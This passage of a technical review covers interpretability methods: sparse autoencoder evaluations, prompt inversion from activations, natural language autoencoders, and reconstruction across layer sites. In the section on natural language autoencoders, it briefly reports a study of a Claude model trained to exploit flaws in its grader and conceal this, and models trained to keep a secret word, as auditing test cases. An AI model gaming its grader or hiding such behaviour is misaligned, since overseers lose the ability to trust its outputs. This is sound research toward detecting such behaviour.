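Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. They report 0.69 for the baselines against 0.72 for the SAEs on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, but they take the best baseline separately for each measure. At layer 12, the frozen decoder comes closest on probing but does badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. Across all three sites and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.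 With only three seeds, some of the remaining differences may also be real.

However, the probing gap at layer 12 is small enough to be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one SAE from that layer five times and found that two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gaps at layer 19 are larger, at 0.05 to 0.08.

Editing barely worked at the other two sites, so we can't use the scores there to distinguish learned latents from random ones. An edit that did nothing would score 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone, an average of 0.5. Every SAE at those sites, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Editing did work at layer 12, where the fully trained SAE clearly beat both fully frozen versions.

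The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive baseline, but it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of lying within a similarity of 0.8 of any random starting direction. But a latent doesn't have to get that close to be useful. If $r$ is its starting direction and $f$ is a feature, which in 2,304 dimensions will be almost perpendicular to $r$, the latent can move to

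$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

This has the required similarity of 0.8 with $r$ and a similarity of 0.6 with $f$. The encoder can also learn exactly when $f$ is present, so the baseline could have learned a good deal about the features. Raising the required similarity with $r$ to 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with $f$. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so the baseline's performance doesn't depend entirely on the looser limit.

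Automated interpretability results were similarly mixed. In this test, one language model describes a latent from example texts, and another uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new texts. At layer 12, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, where the activation patterns are random projections, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. A good description is therefore some evidence that a latent's activation pattern was learned, but not that its direction matches a feature.

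### SAEs on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the SAEs normally but randomised the language model. They used the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared models with trained weights, weights from before training, and random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In many settings, SAEs had similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on the random and trained models, although the interpretability gap was wider in small models. Interpretability fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

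A random network can produce interpretable latents because it preserves structure that is already in the text. If a token's embedding is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the directions but not the sparse code $z$. Real layers are not linear, but Heap and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy network with a nonlinearity. An SAE that finds a latent for the word "lion" in an untrained network may be describing that network correctly, but it hasn't found anything the network learned.

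Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, whereas in random models latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer. An early-layer latent that responds to a single word is therefore poor evidence of learning, since an untrained network would yield one too. A late-layer latent that responds to many words with a related meaning is much better evidence. The interpretability score doesn't distinguish these two kinds of latent, so plotting it by layer wouldn't show the difference.

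### Different seeds, different latents

If an SAE uncovered a unique set of features, two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the latents of such runs one to one. They counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an MLP in Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

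Better reconstruction can come with less agreement between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a similar one, and unstable if at most 5% do. When they raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but the stable share fell from 62% to 50%. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty explained only 0.83 of the variance, yet 81% of its latents were stable. Longer training didn't eliminate unstable latents, whose share in the standard TopK SAE levelled off at about 8%.

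An unstable latent can still be meaningful. In a synthetic test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, while a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the seed determines which set an SAE learns. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also spanned similar regions of activation space from run to run, though their individual directions differed.

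Stability across seeds also does not prove that a latent is correct. Every seed could produce the merged "French legal documents" latent from the earlier example, and that latent would still misrepresent the network's variables.

Measuring stability reveals one failure that interpretability scores do not. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on an untrained GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had good descriptions.

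### The case for real features

The best argument that SAEs find real features comes from using their latents to edit the facts a model states. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the fully trained SAE's editing score was 0.22 above that of an edit that does nothing, compared with 0.05 for an SAE with a frozen decoder and 0.14 for one with a frozen encoder. Learned latents evidently give better control over those facts. But the editing method learns which latents to swap, so a group of latents may succeed together even if none of them matches a feature.

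Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents from the reconstructions harmed GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents are active a little under half as often, so the larger set was still active more often in total. Stable latents were also about 4.5 times as likely to have a description that predicted their activity perfectly on held-out text. Unstable ones more often responded to word fragments, such as "Tor" at the start of a word. The latents that reappear across runs therefore matter more to the model's output, which is further evidence that they are not arbitrary.

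Some latents also reappear in separately trained models, even across architectures such as transformers and Mamba, a state-space model. The SAE's random seed can't explain these matches, but shared text might, since single-word latents appear even in untrained networks. Matches between latents that respond to many different words are therefore more convincing.

Together, these results support treating the common, reproducible latents as approximations to something the network uses, but not treating the whole dictionary as a list of the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their baselines as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a judgment of SAEs themselves.

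### Evidence at different depths

Researchers can measure reconstruction in every layer with Gemma Scope, but evidence about feature recovery is much less complete. The frozen baselines cover three layers, all in the residual stream and none in the first two fifths of a network. Most of Chanin's noise estimates come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents only at layer 7 of GPT-2. Synthetic benchmarks have no layers. The untrained-transformer control covers every layer in the smallest models and every fourth layer in the largest, but only in the residual stream.

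Seed stability is the closest thing to a measure of feature recovery by depth. In GPT-2, with 16,384 latents, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that were unstable across seeds fell from 22% at layer 4 to 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. In Pythia-160M, with 65,536 latents, it rose from 5% at layer 4 to 47% at layer 7, then fell to 11% at layer 10. Paulo and Belrose found that feature overlap between runs in Pythia's MLPs was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. They also found more overlap for MLPs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, but not in Pythia.

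Early layers often have less reproducible latents, but their features may not be harder to find. SAEs on GPT-2 Small's early layers need more training tokens to converge, and Gerasimov and colleagues used the same number for every layer. Early layers may also contain more of the word-fragment latents that tend to be unstable at any depth. Training the early-layer SAEs for longer would help separate these explanations.

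## Does information about the input disappear with depth?

In principle, a language model's activations identify the prompt at every depth. How easily a given tool can use that information varies from layer to layer, which mostly explains why the tool recovers less about the prompt from some layers than from others.

### Information present and information usable

The data-processing inequality limits what later layers can hold. Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, measures in bits how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. For any function $t$,

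$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

The embeddings specify every token, so the states of all token positions together start with all the information about the prompt. Each layer computes its states only from those of the previous layer, so it can keep or lose this information but can't add to it.

A single position can gain information because attention brings it in from other positions, as it did for the second "black" in the earlier "blackboard" example. This doesn't violate the inequality, since the position's new state depends on the old states of several positions, not just its own.

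The inequality also ignores how hard the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains everything the plain text does, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can use, such as all linear classifiers:

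$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|X)$ is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest that any can reach without seeing $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller set, processing $X$ can increase usable information.

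Suppose a state holds two independent random bits, $a$ and $b$, and $Y$ is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The state determines $Y$, so the mutual information is one bit. But the two cases where $Y$ is 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0), have the same average as the two where it is 0. A linear classifier can't achieve a lower log loss than by always answering 50%, so the usable information is zero. Now let a layer add one neuron, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is 1 only when both bits are. Then

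$$Y = a + b - 2h$$

and a linear classifier reads $Y$ perfectly. Usable information has risen from zero to one bit, while the mutual information was one bit throughout. If the next layer kept only $Y$ and dropped $a$ and $b$, the state would lose half of its two bits, and a probe for $Y$ would still score 100%.

So a probe's accuracy can rise with depth while the total information falls. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) uses this trade-off to explain why linear probes on speech models can do best at middle layers, a result that would otherwise seem to violate the inequality.

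How much information a probe can extract also depends on how much training data it has. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that, under mild conditions, a model's representations contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. But with very few training examples, a probe could extract less from the high-dimensional states of BERT, an early Google language model, than from a simple label for each word.

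Probing curves can also mislead when a property depends partly on the word itself. Most words are usually used as one part of speech, so a probe can do well just by identifying the word. If the word is harder to identify in deep layers, the score falls even if those layers represent its grammatical role better. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) measured only what a layer adds to the word's context-free embedding. By that measure, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than researchers had thought.

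### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The inequality allows a network to lose information but doesn't determine whether it will. Under the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues mentioned earlier, decoder-only language models lose none, even in the final state of the last token. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length and at least one attention head per block. The weights must start from a continuous random distribution and go through a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. The activation function GELU meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't because it has a sharp corner at zero.

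The proof takes two different prompts, $s$ and $s'$, and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights $\theta$:

$$D(\theta) = \|r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\|^2$$

Every component is analytic, so $D$ is too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, $\theta_1 - \theta_2$ is zero only along a line in the plane, whereas ReLU$(\theta_1)$, which isn't analytic, is zero on half the plane.

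One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first possibility. If the prompts differ in the last token, we can set the blocks' outputs to zero, so that the last state contains only that token's embedding and position, and give the two tokens different embeddings. If they differ only earlier, one head can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ and copy information about the token there to the last position. So $D$ isn't zero everywhere, and random initial weights have zero probability of making the two prompts collide. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

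A gradient step can't squeeze a region of weight space that has volume onto the set where $D$ is zero, so training doesn't cause collisions this way. The factor by which a step stretches or shrinks volume is also an analytic function of the weights, and it is nonzero for at least one choice of weights, so it is zero almost nowhere. The same argument applies to every step.

One can build exceptions by hand, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings, but finite precision is a more practical limit. The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, while real transformers use a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* A state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16-bit precision. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so a single state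 can't distinguish all possible prompts of 4,000 tokens. The limit is higher for ordinary text, which is far more predictable than random tokens. The full set of states avoids this limit because it grows with every token.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 at the middle layer and 0.620 at the last. Activations in the residual stream also tend to grow with depth, so the increase doesn't show that deep layers separate prompts better.

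### Recovering the prompt token by token

SIPIT, the token-by-token search described earlier, needs the model's weights and the state of every position at one layer. With these, it can recover a 20-token GPT-2 prompt in at most about a million checks. With only the last position's state, a search would have to consider whole prompts, and there are about $10^{94}$ of that length. The theorem implies that recovery from that state alone is possible, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work.

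In GPT-2 Small, SIPIT took an average of 28 seconds per prompt when gradients guided the choice of candidates and 3,890 seconds when it tried them in random order. Both versions recovered every token. For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, the time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Each check takes longer at a deep layer because the candidate has to pass through more blocks, so deep layers probably need fewer checks, as Nikolaou and colleagues also suggest.

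Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits takes a model outside the theorem's assumptions, but it caused no collisions in the models tested. In three of them, the smallest distance between final-layer states grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5. With 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, SIPIT recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token, or roughly 60 candidates for Mistral and 270 for Llama. If the states themselves are noisy, recovery is guaranteed when the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. If those states are 0.1 apart, an error of 0.04 is harmless, but an error of 0.06 could make the wrong token fit better.

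SIPIT's perfect accuracy is weak evidence about how much of the input any single state retains. When the algorithm reaches a position, it has already recovered all the earlier tokens, so it only needs the state to identify the token at that position. It would work equally well in a network where each state retained information about only its own token.

When Słowikowski and Majewski used gradient-based search to recover tokens from GPT-2's last-layer states, the tokens it most often got wrong were "the", commas, "and" and "of". The embeddings of such tokens lie close together, so a small remaining error makes the search pick a neighbouring token. Names, digits and technical terms are farther apart and easier to recover. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while the search's most accurate setting took 30.6 seconds and recovered 96%.

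Someone using their method can check a result without having the original text, because the predicted states stop matching the observed ones after a wrong token. By the end of a ten-token prompt, the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than in a successful recovery.

### Recovery scores by depth

Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested how well inputs can be recovered at several depths in larger models. They were studying the privacy risk when one party runs the first layers of a model and sends the resulting activations to another. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, they tried to recover 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens from the states at all positions. They used two search methods, one designed for shallow layers and one for deep layers. The F1 score measures how well the recovered tokens match the true ones, and an exact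 match means that the whole prompt is correct.

| Layer | Method | F1 | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shallow | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| 8 | Shallow | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| 8 | Deep | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| 16 | Deep | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| 24 | Deep | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| 32 | Deep | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Recovery gets worse with depth, but the scores don't measure how much information remains. At layer 8, one method exactly recovered eight times as many prompts as the other from the same states. The F1 score also rises from layer 16 to layer 24, although the data-processing inequality rules out any gain in information. Dong and colleagues found many stray tokens from other languages in the layer 16 results. They suspect the cause is the optimisation, which stopped improving after 20,000 steps at layer 16 but continued to 30,000 at layer 24.

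Changing the model and search settings affected recovery more than many layers of depth did. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, which also has 32 layers, the best settings gave F1 scores of 97.9 and 96.7 on the 25 longest prompts from each of two medical datasets, and 92.1 and 94.5 on coding prompts. The longest prompt had 4,112 tokens and was recovered with an F1 score of 86.9. None of these long prompts was recovered exactly, but at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 64% of the long prompts from one coding dataset were.

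Dong and colleagues also trained a separate model to translate middle-layer states into text without access to the weights. It recovered 61% of short prompts exactly when they were similar to its training data, with an F1 score of 96.9. On longer and less similar prompts, the figures fell to 13% and 65.8. A trained model can guess likely text in addition to decoding the activation, so its score partly reflects how familiar the prompts are.

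### Describing an activation in words

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, tries to describe a single activation in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the language model being studied. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Both first learn from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text passages. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

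Their main NLAs, for three Claude models, read the residual stream two-thirds of the way through the network. The versions for open models read at a similar depth. kitft's collection *NLA Models* lists layer 53 of 80 for Llama-3.3-70B and layer 20 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B. After the initial training on summaries, the descriptions typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80% in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, and from 38% to 71% for Gemma-3-27B. These figures aren't directly comparable with SAE scores on raw activations, because the method rescales every activation to the same length.

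The content of the descriptions depends on the layer the NLA reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a Claude model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to hide this. Descriptions from an NLA that read just before the middle of the network mentioned those flaws as a general phenomenon. Descriptions from NLAs at two-thirds depth mentioned particular habits, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but not their common cause.

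Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and then gave it activations from other layers. They used versions of the model trained to keep a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA's descriptions revealed the secret more reliably from early-layer activations than from layer 24. The six were the cases that showed this pattern, so they don't establish a general rule. An NLA that received layers 8 to 35 together did better on the same six, but requiring it to reconstruct additional layers didn't help.

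Their experiments also give a realistic example of usable information. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a writer's age group, a writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. The descriptions came from that text, so they couldn't contain more information about the writer, but they made the information easier for Qwen3-8B to use. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate from the text alone.

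However, many details in the descriptions are invented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked descriptions from four of the released NLAs against the source texts and found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. This range overstates the share of false claims, because "unsupported" includes claims that the text neither confirms nor rules out. When one source text gave a singer's real name, the description correctly indicated that a real name was involved but supplied several false ones. The descriptions were still informative enough that a language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

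It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the variance explained, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

A description can contain invented claims and still be rewarded, because the reward measures only whether the activation can be recovered from the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related system by Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates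 95.7% of the time. That task can require little information, since ten bits are enough to give each candidate a unique label, and the labels wouldn't have to describe anything.

The reward can also ignore true information. Lek and colleagues consider four equally likely activations, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For activations of unit length, the lowest average squared error that a reconstructor can reach is

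$$2 - 2\|\mu\|$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit the description. With no description at all, the average is zero and the error is 2. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the error stays at 2 and the verbaliser gains nothing by saying it. Lek and colleagues changed the reward to take account of the whole set of possible activations, which limited the growth in unsupported claims while keeping most of the gain in useful information.

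Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their order reduced the variance explained only slightly, though, so the reconstructor seems to rely largely on their ordinary meaning rather than on a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims about the general theme were true more often than specific details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. An NLA is therefore more useful for suggesting what an activation represents than for confirming it.

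### Inversion and sparse codes

When a prompt can be recovered almost exactly from a model's activations, missing information about the prompt is an unlikely explanation for poor sparse reconstruction. Such recovery doesn't show that a sparse code exists, as the earlier example of the rotated list of numbers illustrates.

Inversion can also depend on differences too small to have much effect on an SAE's reconstruction error, so a low error doesn't guarantee that the prompt is still recoverable. The two closest first-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart. Giving both the same reconstruction would barely raise an SAE's FVU, but its output would no longer show which of the two prompts was used.

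The recovered prompt also doesn't show what the model has worked out from it. In the XOR example, one can recover $a$ and $b$ equally well before and after the layer adds its neuron, but a linear reader can get their XOR only from the later state. Inversion gives the same answer both times, so a researcher has to examine how the state represents the bits to find that change.

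## Do residual streams, MLP outputs and attention outputs reconstruct equally well?

In the Gemma models, SAEs reconstruct activations from all three sites about equally well, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction harms the model's predictions most. Studies of Qwen3 and Llama models rank the sites differently. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how the studies measured the damage and where they read the activations.

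Four public suites have SAEs for every layer at all three sites. Google trained Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* introduces Qwen3-Instruct SAE, which covers two of Alibaba's chat models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a suite trained on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The table lists only SAEs available at all three sites.

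| Suite | Model | Latents | L0 | Training text | Attention read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B | 16K, 65K | Several per site | Similar to Gemma 1's pretraining data | Before $W_O$ |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 16K, 131K | Several per site | Same | Before $W_O$ |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 | Similar to Gemma 3's pretraining data | Before $W_O$ |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3-1.7B | 16K, 65K | 80, 160 | Educational web pages | After $W_O$ |
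| | Qwen3-4B | 16K | 80 | Same | After $W_O$ |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K, 128K | 50 | Web pages, books, code and scientific papers | After $W_O$ |

### The Gemma models

Lieberum and colleagues compared the three sites at equal L0, at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. They used 2,048 passages and excluded start, end and padding tokens. FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was higher for the residual stream. The paper plots both measures but doesn't tabulate them, so the results support a ranking of the sites better than an exact gap between them.

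Outlier tokens probably don't explain the equal FVU, because Delisle and Tan found that they barely distort the scores in this suite. The higher delta loss is consistent with the difference in size between the stream and a single layer's output. Lieberum and colleagues also found that replacing the whole stream with its average raises the loss far more than doing the same to one layer's output.

McDougall and colleagues report the same ranking for Gemma 3. Their training penalty pulls each SAE towards a chosen L0, so the SAEs at different sites should match in sparsity. However, the plot they cite shows only residual-stream SAEs from Gemma 3 1B. Equal FVU is also weaker evidence in this suite, because Delisle and Tan found that outliers roughly halve the reported values. If outliers affect the residual stream more than the other two sites, its ordinary content is harder to reconstruct than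 the reported FVU suggests.

### The Qwen3 models

The Qwen3 results differ from Gemma's on both measures. The SAEs use the JumpReLU design, as Gemma's do, with one set of training settings for every site. Those for Qwen3-1.7B learned from 5 billion tokens and those for Qwen3-4B from 7 billion. (The suite also includes a third model, Qwen3-8B, but only the residual stream of its first nine layers, and the paper does not score those SAEs.)

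In Qwen3-1.7B, explained variance was high at all three sites throughout the network, except at the attention output of layer 2, where the 65K dictionary did poorly at both values of L0. On the loss measure, the residual stream and MLP outputs did better than attention outputs.

On the loss measure, the SAEs at the residual stream and the MLP output preserved most of the model's performance in layers 0 and 1, did markedly worse in layers 2 to 4, and gradually improved from layer 5 to layer 27. Doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on explained variance averaged over layers, but generally improved the loss measure.

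Explained variance differed more clearly between components in Qwen3-4B. It was high for the residual stream and attention outputs but notably lower for MLP outputs in the middle layers. Attention outputs again ranked last on the loss measure, despite their high explained variance.

The paper proposes explanations for all of these patterns but doesn't test them. It suggests that errors in attention outputs do more harm because these outputs depend closely on context, and that middle-layer MLPs hold more entangled features. It describes layers 2 to 4 as a transitional stage where features mix, and argues that the dip is unlikely to be an artefact of either site because it appears at both. But outlier tokens could produce a dip at both sites if the MLPs in those layers write the outliers into the residual stream.

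The paper also found that the 65K dictionary was less stable than the 16K one at attention outputs, and suggests that the larger dictionary splits stable features into less consistent pieces. Too little training could also reduce stability. Gao and colleagues estimate that a dictionary four times as large needs about 2.3 times as many tokens, but both sizes were trained on 5 billion.

### A rise in loss or a share recovered

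The Qwen3 ranking conflicts with Gemma's only if both studies measured the same thing. The Qwen3 paper calls its measure "delta LM loss", which is Lieberum and colleagues' name for the raw rise in loss. But it gives no formula, and it describes the measure as how far the model's original performance "can be recovered". That sounds more like loss recovered, which divides by the rise in loss caused by deleting the activations.

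Kissane and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024, in an early study of SAEs on attention outputs. They trained an SAE for every layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 3 and 21 active latents on average. Loss recovered ranged from 76% at layer 8 to 99% at layer 0. At layer 6 of the first-generation Gemma 2B, it was 75% with 90 active latents. They warned that loss recovered would probably make SAEs on the residual stream look better than they are, and advised others to record the raw losses too.

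*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports raw increases in loss for attention outputs. In Qwen3-8B, on the same collection of educational web pages that Qwen3-Instruct SAE uses, the paper's standard TopK SAEs raised the loss by 0.0030 at layer 8 and 0.0013 at layer 26. If attention outputs in the smaller Qwen3 models behave similarly, attention would rank last on a raw measure only if the residual-stream SAEs raised the loss by even less.

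Residual streams, MLP outputs and attention outputs probably don't reconstruct equally well, judging by results from Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 15, Wang and colleagues' standard attention SAE raised the loss by 0.0084. He and colleagues' residual-stream SAE raised it by 0.162 at the same layer, about 19 times as much, although it had four times as many latents and both SAEs aimed for 50 active latents. The two papers trained their SAEs differently and may have used different test text, but those differences alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

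Scoring by the share of loss recovered instead of delta loss could easily reverse the order. In the earlier example, the residual-stream SAE had the higher loss recovered even though its delta loss was ten times as large. So the Qwen3 scores are probably shares, and they may not conflict with Gemma's. This can't be confirmed without a formula or the raw losses.

### Llama Scope

He et al. do define delta loss as a raw difference, so their conflict with Gemma is harder to explain. They report that residual-stream SAEs generally did better than SAEs at other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss. L0 can differ between sites because they convert their TopK SAEs to JumpReLU after training. At layer 15, their residual-stream SAE raised the loss by 0.162. For their attention SAE to do worse there, it would have to raise the loss by more than that, which is about 19 times the increase from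 Wang et al.'s attention SAE.

Their explained variance also differs from the usual measure. It is

$$1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

which divides the error by the activation's squared length, not by its variance around the mean. A large average activation therefore raises the score. Suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained at two sites. At a site with a mean of zero, it scores 70%. At a site where the mean accounts for 60% of the average squared length, the error is only 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of that length, and the score is 88%. If the residual stream has a larger shared component than the other sites, this measure favours it.

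He and colleagues conjecture that the residual stream reconstructs better because of cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each contribute a small part of one feature. If ten layers each add a tenth of the strength of "this text is in French", the stream eventually contains the feature at full strength, while each layer's output contains only a faint version that an SAE could treat as noise. This may happen for some features, but the conjecture would also predict a lower FVU for the residual stream in Gemma, where Lieberum and colleagues found little difference.

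### How many dimensions attention outputs use

Wang and colleagues found a more general difference between the sites, which is that attention outputs vary mainly along a limited set of directions. For each site, they collected 10 million activations, subtracted the mean and removed rare activations of extreme length. They then used singular value decomposition to find perpendicular directions of decreasing variation. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value for direction $k$, which is proportional to the standard deviation along it, the effective rank is

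$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Activations with an effective rank of 60% of the width can still vary in the other 40% of dimensions. For example, four directions with equal standard deviations have an effective rank of 4. If the standard deviations are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank falls to 2.2, although all four directions still vary and the first has 97% of the variance.

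At layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was 61% of the width for the attention output and 88% for the residual stream. The table shows Wang and colleagues' figures for the middle layer of several other models, as shares of each model's width.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English text | 57% | 77% | 86% |
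| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 65% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 44% | 58% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 58% | 87% | 77% |
| Qwen3-8B, GitHub code | 59% | 85% | 49% |

Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every case. Their rank was also lower than the residual stream's in most cases, but not in Qwen3-4B or in Qwen3-8B on code. Wang and colleagues' claim that attention outputs consistently have the lowest rank is therefore too strong.

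They also tested whether removing the low-variance directions affects the model's loss. In Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the top 39% of the attention output's directions was enough to recover 99% of the loss increase caused by deleting that output. MLP outputs needed 95% of their directions and the residual stream 97%. The 99% threshold is, if anything, stricter for attention, because deleting an attention output usually raises the loss less, so the remaining 1% is a smaller absolute increase.

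The output matrix $W_O$ is part of the cause. The variance of the attention output along a direction is the variance of the head results along the matching direction, multiplied by how much $W_O$ stretches it. Wang and colleagues found that $W_O$ shrinks many of the weaker directions further, which lowers the effective rank. They suggest an intuitive explanation, which is that each head writes into its own small subspace of the stream, and these subspaces overlap in practice, although together they could fill the whole space.

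### Why explained variance ranks the sites differently

Low dimensionality should make a site easier to reconstruct, because a fixed number of latents can capture more of the variance when it lies along fewer directions. This fits the odd result for Qwen3-4B, whose middle-layer MLP outputs had the lowest explained variance of the three sites and also have the highest effective rank. The residual stream and attention output reconstructed well, and both have unusually low effective ranks. This explanation doesn't require MLP features to be especially entangled, but the match is at only one layer, and rank and explained variance were measured on different text.

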